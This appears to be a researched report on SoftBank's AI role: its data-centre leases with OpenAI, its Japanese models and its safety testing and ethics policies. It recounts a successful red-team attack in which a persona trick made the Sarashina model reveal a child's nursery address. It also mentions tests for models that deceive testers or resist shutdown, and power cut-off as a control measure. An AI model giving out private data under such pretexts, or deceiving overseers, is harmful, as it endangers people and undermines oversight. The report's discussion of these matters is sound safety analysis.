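According to Latitude Media (2026), SB Energy began in 2019 as a developer of renewable power and moved into data centres only in 2025, when it bought Studio 151, which builds and runs them. SoftBank Group owns most of SB Energy. Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an automated summary of SB Energy's November filing, gives revenue of $177.1 million for the first nine months of 2026, nearly all from electricity.

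SB Energy plans to spend about $176 billion over roughly six years, but it had less than $1 billion of unrestricted cash in September. It will have to borrow most of the money, and lenders will look mainly at whether OpenAI can pay its rent. SB Energy's data-centre contracts are worth more than $400 billion. Spread over 20 years, that is about $20 billion a year, or 40% of OpenAI's annualised revenue in November 2026, and OpenAI must also buy the chips.

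SB Energy also gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, as part of the package to get it as a tenant at the Texas site. W.Media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* (2026) reports that SB Energy treats the warrants as a discount on OpenAI's rent. They were worth $3.6 billion in January and $5.5 billion in June, according to Hindustan Times' *The $5.5 Billion Perk SoftBank’s Data-Center Venture Offered to Land OpenAI*, a Wall Street Journal story. OpenAI can use more of them as SB Energy's market value rises, which gives it a financial interest in its landlord's success. SB Energy also promised to buy at least $50 million of OpenAI's software and services through 2028.

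*SoftBank-backed SB Energy moves closer to public markets with US IPO filing* (Basil, 2026) reported that SB Energy lost $3.21 billion in the first half of 2026. The warrants also explain much of this loss, because SB Energy records a loss when they rise in value, although it pays out no cash. Excluding specified non-cash items, its loss for the first nine months was $117.3 million.

SoftBank Group wanted to list SB Energy on the stock market as early as September 2026, at a valuation above $50 billion, according to CNA's *SoftBank hires banks for US IPOs of SB Energy* (2026). SB Energy published its prospectus at the start of that month and hoped to raise $5 billion to $7 billion. By late October it was considering waiting until December or 2027, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者！软银旗下SB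 Energy考虑推迟IPO，600亿美元估值遇冷* (2026), attributes the possible delay to cooling demand for such listings. Yields had jumped on some bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, and Firmus, an Australian cloud company, had withdrawn its listing.

SB Energy filed again on November 19, so it still plans to list. The delay also holds up $1.5 billion from Nvidia, which has promised to buy shares at the listing price. Even $8.5 billion from the listing and Nvidia together would cover only about 5% of SB Energy's planned spending.

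### The sites in Texas and Ohio

SB Energy is the developer of all four sites below. The capacities come from Quartr's summary, except Scurry County's, which comes from the Wall Street Journal story.

| Site | Capacity | Tenant | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milam County, Texas | 753 megawatts | OpenAI | Under construction |
| Cosmos, Austin, Texas | 50 megawatts | A SoftBank affiliate, for 15 years | Under construction |
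| Scurry County, Texas | 900 megawatts | None by August | In development |
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | 8,000 megawatts | OpenAI, for 20 years | Leases signed, construction not started |

Reports often give larger numbers for the same sites. OpenAI describes Milam County as a 1.2-gigawatt site. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026) describes Ohio as a 10-gigawatt campus, of which OpenAI leases 8 "IT-GW". An IT-gigawatt counts only the power that reaches the computers, while the larger figures usually include cooling and electrical losses. Cooling probably explains the whole difference in Ohio. In Milam County, cooling would have to use an unusually large share of the power to explain the difference, so that site may have room for more computers than OpenAI has leased.

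OpenAI agreed to lease the Milam County site in January 2026, when it invested in SB Energy. SB Energy is to build and operate the site and power it with solar and batteries. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), SoftBank's lawyers, the two companies also agreed to a non-exclusive partnership that combines OpenAI's own data-centre design with SB Energy's construction and power work.

Cosmos adds nothing directly to OpenAI's supply because the tenant is SoftBank, whose affiliate will pay about $2.5 billion in rent over 15 years. Haaland (2026), in *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center*, found that SB Energy called the site a data centre dozens of times in its prospectus, while its spokesperson was telling a local newspaper that it would be a research and development centre. Both descriptions may be true, since Graphcore, SoftBank's chip designer, has put its American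 engineering headquarters there, but the neighbours learned about the data centre from the prospectus.

The partners' September 2025 announcement also included a SoftBank site at Lordstown, Ohio. The other three leased sites account for all of SB Energy's 8.8 gigawatts of contracted capacity, so that figure excludes Lordstown.

### The Ohio campus

The PORTS-Pike Technology Campus would be in Pike County, southern Ohio, at and around a former uranium-enrichment plant owned by the US Department of Energy. SB Energy said in a notice on a US government permitting site that the data centres would be on about 2,700 acres of private land beside the plant. The campus would have up to 17 buildings, and OpenAI signed a separate lease for each in August 2026. The first phase is due to open in 2028, according to Plant Services' *Nvidia secures AI compute capacity at data center campus in Ohio*. By comparison,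 SpaceX's Colossus data centres have 1 gigawatt of capacity and Meta is planning 5 gigawatts in Louisiana, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data centre in US* (2026).

A new 9.2-gigawatt gas plant is to supply most of the electricity. The US government will own the plant and Japan will finance it under a trade deal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*, another Wall Street Journal story. SoftBank and SB Energy will also spend at least $4.2 billion on the regional grid.

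Nvidia, which will be the only supplier of AI chips for the first phase, has guaranteed part of the campus's value to make it easier for SB Energy to borrow. If OpenAI left, the guarantee would work as follows:

1. SB Energy would look for another tenant at the same rent.
2. If it found none, it would try to sell the site.
3. Nvidia would pay any shortfall in the value, up to $105 billion if the whole first phase was complete.

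Nvidia's guarantee covers the first phase, which is 4.25 of the 8 gigawatts, and Nvidia can choose to extend it to the rest. It had considered guaranteeing everything, at about $250 billion, but its shares fell 5% when the plan became public. The Journal's sources said that the smaller guarantee protects the value of the buildings and not OpenAI's rent. But *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) cites a blog post by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that also mentions defined portions of lease and power payments. The Journal's sources added that the guarantee applies only to finished buildings. SB Energy and its lenders therefore carry the risk that construction goes wrong.

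SB Energy still needs local agreement. Salley (2026) reports in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* that the county commissioners approved a non-binding term sheet on November 18, after negotiators finished it at 1:30 that morning. Under the terms Pike County (2026) published, each building would pay no property tax for 15 years. The company would instead pay $1.5 billion if it built all 17, and another $300 million in stages as it arranged construction finance for the first, third and fifth buildings. At a crowded public meeting six days later, residents raised concerns about contamination from the old plant, water, noise and illness in their families. The county's lawyer told them that "nothing has been decided", Tackett (2026) reported in *Pike County Residents Pack Waverly Meeting Over Data Center Term Sheet*.

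### How many chips would it hold?

One gigawatt can power roughly 400,000 to 500,000 AI chips, based on Huang's statement to CNBC in September 2025 that 10 gigawatts would power four to five million GPUs. That is 2 to 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for other processors, the network and cooling.

The Ohio campus would then hold four to five million chips, or 235,000 to 295,000 in each of its 17 buildings. This estimate assumes that Huang was counting a site's total power and that future chips will use as much electricity as 2025 chips. New generations tend to use more power per chip and do much more work with it, so by 2028 the campus would probably hold fewer chips than this but have more computing power than four to five million 2025 chips.

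### The $3.7 billion charge and DigitalBridge

SoftBank Group began reserving gas turbines about two years ago, before its projects were final, and had paid about $9.5 billion in advance for power equipment. In November 2026 it took a charge of ¥597.2 billion ($3.7 billion), made up of ¥457.0 billion in advances it could not recover and ¥140.2 billion for changing and settling contracts, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026).

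The main reason seems to be that SoftBank ordered too much. It had reserved more than 13 gigawatts of turbines, nearly 50% more than it needed, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Jolyen (2026), *SoftBank Reports $3.7 Billion Loss From Excess AI Power Equipment Orders*. Goto said the company had hurried to secure equipment and had since decided on a thorough reassessment. The hurry made some sense because manufacturers' order books are full into the early 2030s. Peter Gardett, who runs the energy research company Noreva, told TechCrunch that developers who wanted early delivery effectively had to overbook.

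Lee links the change of plan to the US midterm elections, in which Democratic candidates who opposed data centres won seats. The elections are unlikely to have been the main cause, because Americans voted on November 3 and SoftBank booked the charge for the quarter that ended on September 30. The results could still make later sites harder to build.

The charge appears to reflect a partial cut to SoftBank's turbine order, and does not mean that the company has cancelled the Ohio campus. The excess was about a third of the turbines, and SoftBank wrote off about 30% of its advance payments, although the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders* gives the impression that it cancelled all 13 gigawatts. The remaining capacity is close to the 9.2 gigawatts that the Ohio gas plant needs. SoftBank may also receive up to $2.1 billion in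 rebates on future purchases.

SoftBank Group has also tried to expand into existing data centres. In December 2025 it agreed to buy DigitalBridge, an American asset manager, in a deal valuing it at about $4.0 billion including debt. DigitalBridge invests mostly its clients' money in data centres, mobile-phone towers and fibre networks. The purchase would give SoftBank experienced staff, influence over many sites and a way to raise outside money for new ones, but the clients would still own most of what the funds hold.

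### What control over safety does a landlord have?

SB Energy will own and operate the buildings, and OpenAI will supply the servers and chips. SB Energy can therefore control who enters a building and whether it has power, but it has no obvious way to know what a model can do. It might recognise a large training run from the pattern of electricity use, but it could not tell from that whether the model was dangerous.

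A landlord can help most with physical security. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without OpenAI's safeguards. Fences, guards and staff checks make it harder to steal weights from inside the building or tamper with the machines. SB Energy and OpenAI both want this protection, so they have little reason to disagree about it. These measures do not stop theft over the network, which OpenAI is responsible for preventing if it runs the servers.

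Cutting the power is a stronger measure, but it would stop every task in the building, including ordinary customers' work, and OpenAI could continue at any other site that had a copy of the model. A landlord's ability to cut the power would be most useful if OpenAI itself had lost control of a system and wanted it off quickly, and the companies could agree on a procedure for that in advance. In Ohio, the US government will own the gas plant, so it may have as much control over the electricity as SoftBank does.

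The leases determine whether SB Energy may use these powers against OpenAI's wishes. In prospectus text reproduced by Renaissance Capital, SB Energy describes its business as long-term leases, service level agreements and electricity sales. Service level agreements normally penalise a supplier for failing to keep a service running, which gives a landlord a reason to keep the power on. The Journal's account of the Ohio deal covers the length of the lease and what happens if OpenAI leaves, but mentions no security duties and no right for SB Energy to evict OpenAI over safety. Commercial leases commonly let a landlord act when a tenant stops paying or breaks the law, but a lab could train a dangerous model while paying its rent and obeying the law.

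SB Energy would have financial reasons not to use such a right even if it had one. It told investors that it was "substantially dependent" on OpenAI as tenant and shareholder, according to Mint's *SB Energy heads for IPO* (2026). If it shut OpenAI out, it would lose nearly all its expected rent, and SoftBank Group's OpenAI shares would probably fall in value. A landlord has the most bargaining power before it signs a lease, but at that stage SB Energy was offering OpenAI billions of dollars in warrants. It could still ask for safety terms in leases at new sites, such as Scurry County, particularly if it found tenants other than OpenAI.

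### Would others have built it anyway?

More computing power lets a lab train larger models and run more experiments, so a campus of this size could speed up frontier AI considerably, though how much depends on how OpenAI uses it. Basil says the Stargate data centres are for both training and inference (running finished models for users). Altman emphasised users, saying the Ohio site would "help millions of people use AI". But OpenAI can move chips between the two as it likes, and capacity that serves customers in Ohio frees chips elsewhere for training.

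The Ohio campus can't affect any model trained before 2028. Son's June 2026 forecast puts the arrival of superintelligence at about the time the first buildings open, so the campus matters more if progress is slower than he thinks.

There is good evidence that OpenAI could have found other developers. It is planning a $20 billion campus near Savannah, Georgia, where construction should begin in early 2027. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast* (2026) does not mention any role for SoftBank in the project. Nvidia also has a strong incentive to help any developer that builds for OpenAI, because it hopes to sell hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips for the first phase in Ohio alone.

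But another developer might not have been able to build as much as quickly. Turbines are scarce, and so are places that allow new data centres. The Journal-Constitution reports that eight of the 15 counties along Georgia's coastal motorway have moratoriums on them. SoftBank was willing to pay billions of dollars for equipment before it had final plans. The $3.7 billion charge suggests why a more cautious company might have waited, which could have delayed OpenAI's power by a year or more.

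SoftBank's early turbine orders probably affect the whole industry less than they affect OpenAI. While turbine makers are working at full capacity, every turbine SoftBank reserves is unavailable to other buyers, some of whom would have used it to power data centres for OpenAI's rivals. The orders increase the total supply of turbines only if they lead manufacturers to expand, which takes years.

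## What AI does SoftBank itself build and sell in Japan?

In Japan, SoftBank sells OpenAI's technology through a joint venture and trains smaller models of its own through SoftBank Corp.'s subsidiary SB Intuitions. In April 2026, SoftBank Corp. also helped found Noetra to build a Japanese model for robots, largely with state money. None of these companies trains a frontier model.

### SB OAI Japan and Crystal intelligence

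SoftBank and OpenAI announced their joint venture in February 2025 as SB OpenAI Japan, with a product called "Cristal intelligence", according to Capacity Media's *OpenAI, SoftBank launch joint venture to bring AI agents to Japan*. They planned to start in the summer but did not launch the company until November 5, by which time they had renamed it SB OAI Japan and the product "Crystal intelligence". OpenAI owns 50% of the venture, and C Holdings, which is owned by SoftBank Corp. (51%) and SoftBank Group (49%), owns the rest, according to SoftBank Group (2025). Including its indirect interest through SoftBank Corp., SoftBank Group has a financial interest of about 35% in the venture.

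The venture also scaled back its plan. In February it intended to develop tools and models specifically for Japanese businesses. By November, Crystal intelligence was a package of OpenAI's latest products with help installing them, which makes SB OAI Japan mainly a reseller and consultant.

The package relies on Frontier, a platform for AI agents that OpenAI announced in February 2026. (The name has nothing to do with the term "frontier lab".) Frontier connects agents to a company's data and business software, and lets the company design and manage them in one place. SoftBank Corp.'s *Leveraging OpenAI's Enterprise AI Platform "Frontier"* (2026) argues that difficulties with these connections, and with security, have kept most companies to isolated uses of AI. A corporate customer would use Crystal intelligence roughly like this:

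1. Engineers from SB OAI Japan work alongside the customer's staff and choose tasks for the agents. Jiji Press' *SoftBank Launches New Joint Venture with OpenAI* (2025) gives gathering information and preparing documents as examples.
2. They connect the agents to the customer's data and existing systems.
3. They design the security and governance rules, which would normally include what an agent may open or change.
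4. They put the agents to work and stay on to support them.

In the third step, SoftBank directly influences how people use a frontier model. OpenAI can test a model before release, but it can't test every customer's set-up. An agent with too much access could delete records or send confidential data outside the company.

SoftBank Corp. is the first user. SoftBank Group reported in November 2025 that it had created about 2.5 million custom versions of ChatGPT for internal use. That is about 37 for every employee at the group's consolidated companies, so most of these versions probably get little use.

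SoftBank Corp. said in February 2026 that it was working towards a customer rollout within the year. Part of that rollout had happened by June 16, when Son presented a "patching service" that uses OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses in a company's systems and ways to fix them. *Japan’s tech business SoftBank rolls out OpenAI ‘patches’ against cyberattacks* (Kageyama, 2026) reports that the service is for the 3,000 leading companies behind infrastructure such as airports and power systems. Everyone at the presentation could apply for a free diagnosis. The service is much narrower than agents that work across a whole company, and it is unclear whether customers could buy the full package by late 2026.

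The patching service could still do more for safety than the rest of the venture. AI has made cyberattacks more numerous and more complex, and attackers can't exploit a repaired weakness, whichever model they use. But a list of unrepaired weaknesses in airports and power companies would be very useful to an attacker, so SoftBank will have to protect its diagnoses.

OpenAI also deals directly with large Japanese companies. Under a deal agreed in June, Hitachi will use OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to untangle ageing systems and will get early access to frontier models, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI deepens Japan footprint with Hitachi deal* (2026). SB OAI Japan's exclusive rights therefore seem to cover Crystal intelligence but not OpenAI's models in general.

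### The Sarashina models

SB Intuitions, which SoftBank Corp. owns outright, develops a family of Japanese-language models called Sarashina. When the family was released in June 2024, the company was still training Sarashina2-70B, which has about 70 billion parameters. According to Japan's national institute for communications research (NICT, 2026), it has since released that model and Sarashina2-Vision, which also handles images. It also offers much smaller models, including one with 3 billion parameters.

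SB Intuitions trains its models from scratch. A Japanese developer can save most of the cost of training by taking a free foreign model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and training it further on Japanese text. Koki Wataoka, who leads the safety team at SB Intuitions, thinks this leaves the developer dependent on foreign technology and bound by foreign licences. Wataoka (2025) contrasts the two approaches in *LLM開発段階における安全性‧セキュリティ対策*, a presentation on a Japanese ministry's website.

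SB Intuitions has measured these models mainly on Japanese. For the 2024 release, it averaged results from five sets of questions on common sense, general knowledge and reading comprehension (SB Intuitions, 2024). A high score shows that a model reads Japanese well and knows about Japan, but is a poor guide to whether the model can write complex software or do research, where frontier labs now compete.

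SoftBank Corp. used Sarashina in a project to expand the database behind a Digital Agency website for businesses, according to SB Intuitions' *"Sarashina" Utilized to Support Database Expansion for "G-Biz Portal"* (2026).

SoftBank Corp. supplies SB Intuitions with computing power, and had about 10,000 Nvidia GPUs by July 2025. One of OpenAI's planned buildings in Ohio would hold more than 20 times as many. SB Intuitions also has to share the 10,000 GPUs, because SoftBank Corp. has begun selling outside customers access to its computing infrastructure (SoftBank Corp., 2025).

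### Noetra

SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda each took more than 10% of the new company, now called Noetra, in April 2026, according to The Nation's *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture*. Its original name meant "Japan AI Foundation Model Development", according to *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」実施予定先一覧*, a list from NEDO, the state agency that funds it. Hironobu Tamba, who runs Noetra, spent years building language models at SoftBank, according to The Next Web's *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*. By July the company had 44 investors, including Hitachi, Fujitsu and Japan's three largest banks. Its engineers come from its main shareholders, from the start-up Preferred Networks and from AIST, a national research institute.

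The government chose Noetra and AIST for funding on June 30. Noetra will receive ¥387.3 billion ($2.4 billion) in subsidies, according to Asia Times. News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others* reports that support is expected to total about ¥1 trillion (about $6 billion) over five years. SoftBank Group alone has paid about ten times that total for its stake in OpenAI.

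Noetra has set its targets by what its models should do, and its launch announcement gives no target number of parameters:

| Japanese fiscal year | Planned model |
|---|---|
| From 2026 | A model for language and reasoning, to serve as the core of AI agents |
| By 2028 | A model that handles text, images, video and sound together |
| 2030 | A model that understands physical space, for use in the real world |

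It will start by using other Japanese companies' computers and plans to open its own system of about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs in June 2028. That system would fill about a tenth of one of OpenAI's buildings in Ohio.

Tamba argues for a Japanese model on the grounds that a factory running on foreign AI might have to stop its production lines if a foreign government restricted access. The worry is reasonable, since the US has already imposed such restrictions. On the day Japan announced Noetra's funding, Anthropic said that the US Commerce Department had lifted export controls on Claude Fable 5, one of its latest models. Crystal intelligence, which SoftBank Corp. is selling to Japanese companies while helping to build a Japanese alternative, would expose customers to the same risk because it depends on OpenAI.

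The founders wanted to overtake American and Chinese companies, according to The Nation. That looks out of reach for general models on this budget, but more plausible for factory robots, where Japanese manufacturers have data that foreign labs can't easily get.

### Is SoftBank an investor without a frontier lab?

The description is accurate if the emphasis is on "frontier". SoftBank Corp. trains models from scratch, unlike most investors in AI, but with far less computing power than the leading labs. The gap is harder to express in years, because none of the published tests described here compares Sarashina with a frontier model of 2026. When Wataoka presented his team's progress on safety scores in July 2025, he compared them with those of 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. This suggests that the team measured itself against older models, although a safety score does not measure ability.

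Sarashina probably adds little to frontier risk, because someone who wanted to misuse a language model could already download one of similar size, such as the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. SoftBank's influence on frontier risk comes mainly from its money, its data centres and its sales of OpenAI's products.

### What does SB Intuitions test for?

SB Intuitions takes safety measures at three stages. Before training, it blocks illegal websites, removes adult content and masks personal information in the data. It then tests the trained model by attacking it, and corrects the model's mistakes. Once the model is in use, standing instructions and separate filters are meant to catch remaining problems.

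The attacks, known as red-teaming, pair more than 500 risks with more than 30 styles of attack, which gives over 15,000 combinations. More than 20 people work on attacks every day, according to *Responsible AI Team* (Wataoka, 2025). One successful attack combined a privacy risk with misspelled text. The attacker posed as an actress who had lost her phone and asked for the address of her daughter's nursery school, and Sarashina gave an address. The team wrote a refusal to replace that answer and trained the model on it.

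Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones too. Kurosawa, Takayama and colleagues (2025), who work at SB Intuitions and two other institutions, designed the Japanese Safety Boundary Test to measure this. It pairs harmful requests with similar but harmless ones. For example, a model should refuse to explain how to rob a bank, but should explain how to do it in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The researchers combined five types of request with 12 categories of risk and wrote a safe and an unsafe version of each combination, giving 120 items. They tested eight models, none of them a Sarashina model, and scored each answer from 0 to 3.

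OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest with 2.51, ahead of Qwen2.5 with 2.35. But GPT-4o also graded the answers, including its own. Its grades agreed only moderately with those of human graders, who did not agree well with each other either. When the researchers corrected faults in the grading instructions, GPT-4o's score rose to 2.67. That increase is as large as its lead over Qwen2.5, so the ranking of the top models is not very reliable.

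The team also uses *AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese test set from outside the company. *AnswerCarefully* points out that models trained for safety in English also refuse most obviously harmful requests in Japanese, but that what counts as harmful depends partly on culture. The second version of the set has 1,800 unsafe requests, each with a reference answer.

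The strongest published result concerns guardrails, small models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. In *WildGuardTestJP*, Kavumba, Bertolissi and colleagues (2026) translated an English safety test into Japanese and trained a guardrail based on Sarashina. They report F1 scores out of 100, which rise as a model catches more harmful text and fall as it raises more false alarms.

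| Model | Harmful requests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sarashina guardrail (7 billion parameters) | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| Llama guardrail trained on the same data | 88.5 | 77.0 |
| Best score by any model | 88.5 | 78.5 |
| Ordinary Sarashina2.2 (3 billion parameters) | 59.4 | 15.5 |

The Sarashina guardrail performed about as well as any other model in the test. The Llama version did almost as well, so the result is probably due more to the translated training data than to Sarashina itself. The paper is not peer-reviewed, but the test set is public, so others can check the results.

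In July 2025 Wataoka showed that Sarashina2-Vision would give instructions when given images connected with illegal guns or forged passports. His team was rewriting the training data to fix this. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary questionnaire, SoftBank Corp. said that the model cards for its public models describe their structure, limitations and safety evaluations, but it did not include red-teaming results in its list of what it publishes.

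The 12 categories of the boundary test cover:

- sexual content, violence, discrimination and abusive language
- leaks of personal, corporate or government information
- help with illegal, unethical or dangerous acts
- false or malicious information, and bad advice in specialist fields such as medicine
- excessive reliance on the assistant

Joint research with NICT, which began in February 2026, has a similar scope. It covers invented facts, inappropriate language and copyright.

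None of these published tests measures dangerous capabilities or loss of control. They check, for example, whether Sarashina refuses a request for bomb-making instructions, not whether its answer would help anyone build a bomb. A capability test would remove the safeguards and measure how much the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A test for loss of control would check whether the model deceives its testers or resists shutdown. Wataoka cited Anthropic's frontier red team, which studies such risks, as an example of work with outside experts, but his own example was medical advice, for which SB Intuitions had listed 396 risks.

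Such tests would probably find little in today's Sarashina models, but they would be more useful for Noetra, whose later models are meant to run machines. NEDO's project outline, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, says the trained weights will be released within Japan while the project is still under way. Noetra could not take back downloaded copies, and users could train the safeguards out of them, so Noetra would have to test for dangerous capabilities before each release.

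## What do SoftBank's AI ethics policies require, and whom do they bind?

SoftBank Corp. and 80 affiliated companies have adopted an AI ethics policy for the AI they build, sell and use. SoftBank Group, which buys OpenAI shares, has a shorter set of rules, mostly about how staff use AI at work. Neither the policy nor these rules require anyone to check the safety of OpenAI's models before SoftBank Group pays for more shares.

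Company policies matter a lot in Japan because the law leaves so much to them. Japan's AI Act, which took full effect in September 2025, has 28 articles, but only one really addresses companies and none carries a penalty, according to *日本の AI 法制* (One Asia Lawyers Group, 2026). Government guidelines fill in the details. In July 2026 the cabinet promised to keep the system under constant review, so companies may face stricter rules later.

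### SoftBank Group's rules

SoftBank Group set up an AI Governance Working Group in April 2024 under its Group Risk and Compliance Committee, whose members include directors and senior officers. According to SoftBank Group's *Responsible AI*, the working group discusses what governance structure would suit the whole group. The Legal Unit has coordinated this work since the 2025 financial year, through dialogue with group companies and oversight that respects their "diversity and autonomy". This approach suits a holding company whose subsidiaries run themselves, but it leaves most of the detailed rules to each subsidiary.

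The results go to the risk committee, and to the Sustainability Committee when necessary. The Sustainability Committee does not seem to have spent much time on AI. SoftBank Group's *Our Approach to Sustainability* lists five main topics from the committee's four meetings in the 2025 financial year, including disclosure standards and supply chains but not AI.

SoftBank Group also assesses its group companies every year to monitor their work on AI and the risks they face. These assessments could help the parent notice a subsidiary with poor safeguards. But SoftBank Group's account of them doesn't include the questions, the results or any consequence for a company that does badly, so it is hard to tell how strict they are.

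Within SoftBank Group itself, the Information Security Committee evaluates AI projects before staff develop or adopt them. SoftBank Group has also added six statements on AI to its Code of Conduct. In SoftBank Group's *We Commit to Responsible AI, Diversity, Inclusiveness and Engaging Environment*, staff promise to:

- use AI in business processes with "the highest ethical standards"
- obey the law and internal policies
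- ask the IT, legal and compliance departments for guidance when adopting a new AI system
- protect personal, customer and corporate information
- be responsible for "the content generated by AI and its applications"
- take training on what AI can do and what its risks are

SoftBank Group's code binds every director, officer and employee in the group, including Son and everyone else who approves payments to OpenAI. However, the statements are about using AI at work, so they would guide an employee who wanted to put customer data into a chatbot, but not a director deciding whether to fund a company that trains frontier models.

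SoftBank Group's account of responsible AI also includes a research gift of $15.5 million, which it and Arm announced in May 2025, to Carnegie Mellon University. The university works with Keio University in Tokyo, and the research covers models that handle several languages and types of data, AI for robots, AI that lives alongside people, and AI for science. Some of the work on people and AI may improve safety, but most of the topics concern making AI more capable or useful. The gift equals about 0.02% of what SoftBank Group has paid for its OpenAI shares.

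### SoftBank Corp.'s seven principles

SoftBank Corp.'s *SoftBank AI Ethics Policy* took effect on July 12, 2022, and the company revised it on July 31, 2026. The table summarises its seven principles.

| Principle | Main commitments |
|---|---|
| Human-centred AI | Use AI "only as a decision-making aid", with people involved at every stage |
| Fairness | Respect all people equally and watch for minorities who are hard to see in common data |
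| Transparency and accountability | Keep records that let people check the basis of an AI judgment |
| Safety | Assess risks, restrict use where necessary and keep monitoring after launch |
| Privacy and security | Protect data and respond promptly to incidents |
| Education | Teach people what AI can do, where it fails and what its risks are |
| Innovation | Work with industry, universities and government, and help systems work together |

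Much of the wording is soft. Under the safety principle, for example, SoftBank Corp. will "strive" for AI that does not threaten anyone's life, liberty, dignity or property. That is broad enough to include frontier risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. But the principle sets no threshold at which SoftBank Corp. must restrict a system, so whether it does depends on its internal rules and the people who apply them.

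### Who applies the principles?

Tadashi Iida, SoftBank Corp.'s Chief AI Governance Officer, makes the decisions on AI governance and appoints managers responsible for AI risks. He is also chief risk officer and chief information security officer, according to the company's *AI Ethics and Governance*. Holding all three jobs probably helps him see how AI risks connect with other risks, but it also limits the time he can give to AI.

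The AI Ethics Committee, which dates from April 2024, includes experts from outside the company. It can give advice but cannot stop a product. SoftBank Corp. told the OECD that the committee helps with the company's internal rules and with a sample of cases, so it does not see them all. Its chair, Kyoko Hoashi, runs a unit of the IT Strategy Division, which monitors AI use across the company. The committee's independence therefore comes mainly from its outside members.

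If someone raises a concern about a system, the committee's chair works with the department heads to assess it and respond. For a serious incident, SoftBank Corp. would set up an emergency headquarters under its president and report to ministries if necessary. The company reported in April 2025 that it had not yet had an AI incident.

SoftBank Corp. has one outside certificate for this work, under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems. It is quite recent, since it does not appear in SoftBank Corp.'s *ISO Certifications*, a list dated January 1, 2026. It covers only the management of the AI system behind TASUKI Annotation, a service that prepares customers' data so that generative AI gives more accurate answers, and not the Sarashina models or Crystal intelligence. An auditor certifying a company under this standard confirms that it has a proper process for finding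 and handling risks, which is different from testing whether a model is safe. SoftBank Corp. is considering certificates for other products.

The company's targets for the 2026 financial year are similarly vague about governance. SoftBank Corp.'s *Delivering Next-generation Social Infrastructure to Support a Society that Coexists with AI* gives sizes and dates for data centres, such as a 50-megawatt centre in Tomakomai that should start operating that year. Its whole target for AI governance is "Promote AI governance", with no criterion for judging whether the company has met it.

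### Which companies does the policy cover?

SoftBank Corp. describes the policy as guidelines for officers and employees of the company and of the affiliates that apply it. The policy applied to 88 companies in October 2025, and the 2026 version names 80 affiliates. The list includes SB Intuitions, which trains the Sarashina models; SB OAI Japan, the joint venture with OpenAI; and the payments company PayPay.

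The list does not include SoftBank Group Corp., the Vision Funds or OpenAI. It also leaves out Arm and SB Energy, which belong to the parent, and Noetra, in which SoftBank Corp. is a leading shareholder.

Of the companies the policy covers, SB OAI Japan has the closest tie to OpenAI, which owns half of it. Its staff should follow the seven principles when they install an OpenAI agent for a Japanese customer, but the policy does not apply to the people in California who trained the frontier model behind that agent.

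LY Corporation is also missing from the list because it has its own policy. The eight points in its *Basic Policy on AI Ethics* are much like SoftBank Corp.'s principles on fairness, safety and privacy, but they do not limit AI to helping with decisions. LY Corporation promises to disclose the facts promptly if an incident harms users or society. SoftBank Corp. promises only a prompt response in its policy, though it told the OECD that it planned to disclose significant incidents. LY Corporation has had an expert panel on AI ethics since 2021, three years longer than SoftBank Corp. has had its committee.

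### How would the rules treat an AI agent for a bank?

SoftBank Corp. has sorted AI projects into four risk levels since December 2024: Prohibited, High, Middle and Low. According to its Hiroshima Process report of April 2025, staff first compare a project with the categories in the European Union's AI Act and with a Japanese list of high-risk sectors, which includes finance, energy, telecoms and healthcare. They then consider how many users and how much revenue the project has now and is likely to have in future.

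Suppose SoftBank Corp. wants to sell an AI agent to a Japanese bank. Finance is a high-risk sector, so the project would probably start at High, but its level could also depend on what the agent does. These are four plausible cases:

| What the agent does | Likely level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores people on unrelated social behaviour and closes the accounts of those who score badly | Prohibited | The EU bans social scoring of this kind |
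| Recommends whether to lend to a person | High | It is a financial use, and the EU treats most credit scoring as high-risk |
| Answers customers' questions about fees and branches | Middle, or High because of the sector | It has many users, but mistakes usually do limited harm |
| Tidies up notes of staff meetings | Low, or higher because of the sector | It has few users and little effect on customers |

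The lending agent would then go through these steps:

1. At the planning stage, the team uses a checklist to find risks, such as unfair treatment of some applicants, and estimates how serious they are.
2. The team tests the agent for security weaknesses. If the project includes red-teaming, people also attack it by hand and run automated tests for harmful answers, bias and leaks of private data.
3. Specialists in security, data, law, intellectual property and AI ethics review the project together. Executives take part because the risk is high, and they can ask lawyers for an opinion.
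4. The reviewers check whether a person can examine and change the agent's important decisions. A loan officer should be able to overrule a refusal, for example.
5. SoftBank Corp. releases the agent only if it meets the company's quality standards.
6. After release, the company reviews the agent every few months and keeps checking its performance.

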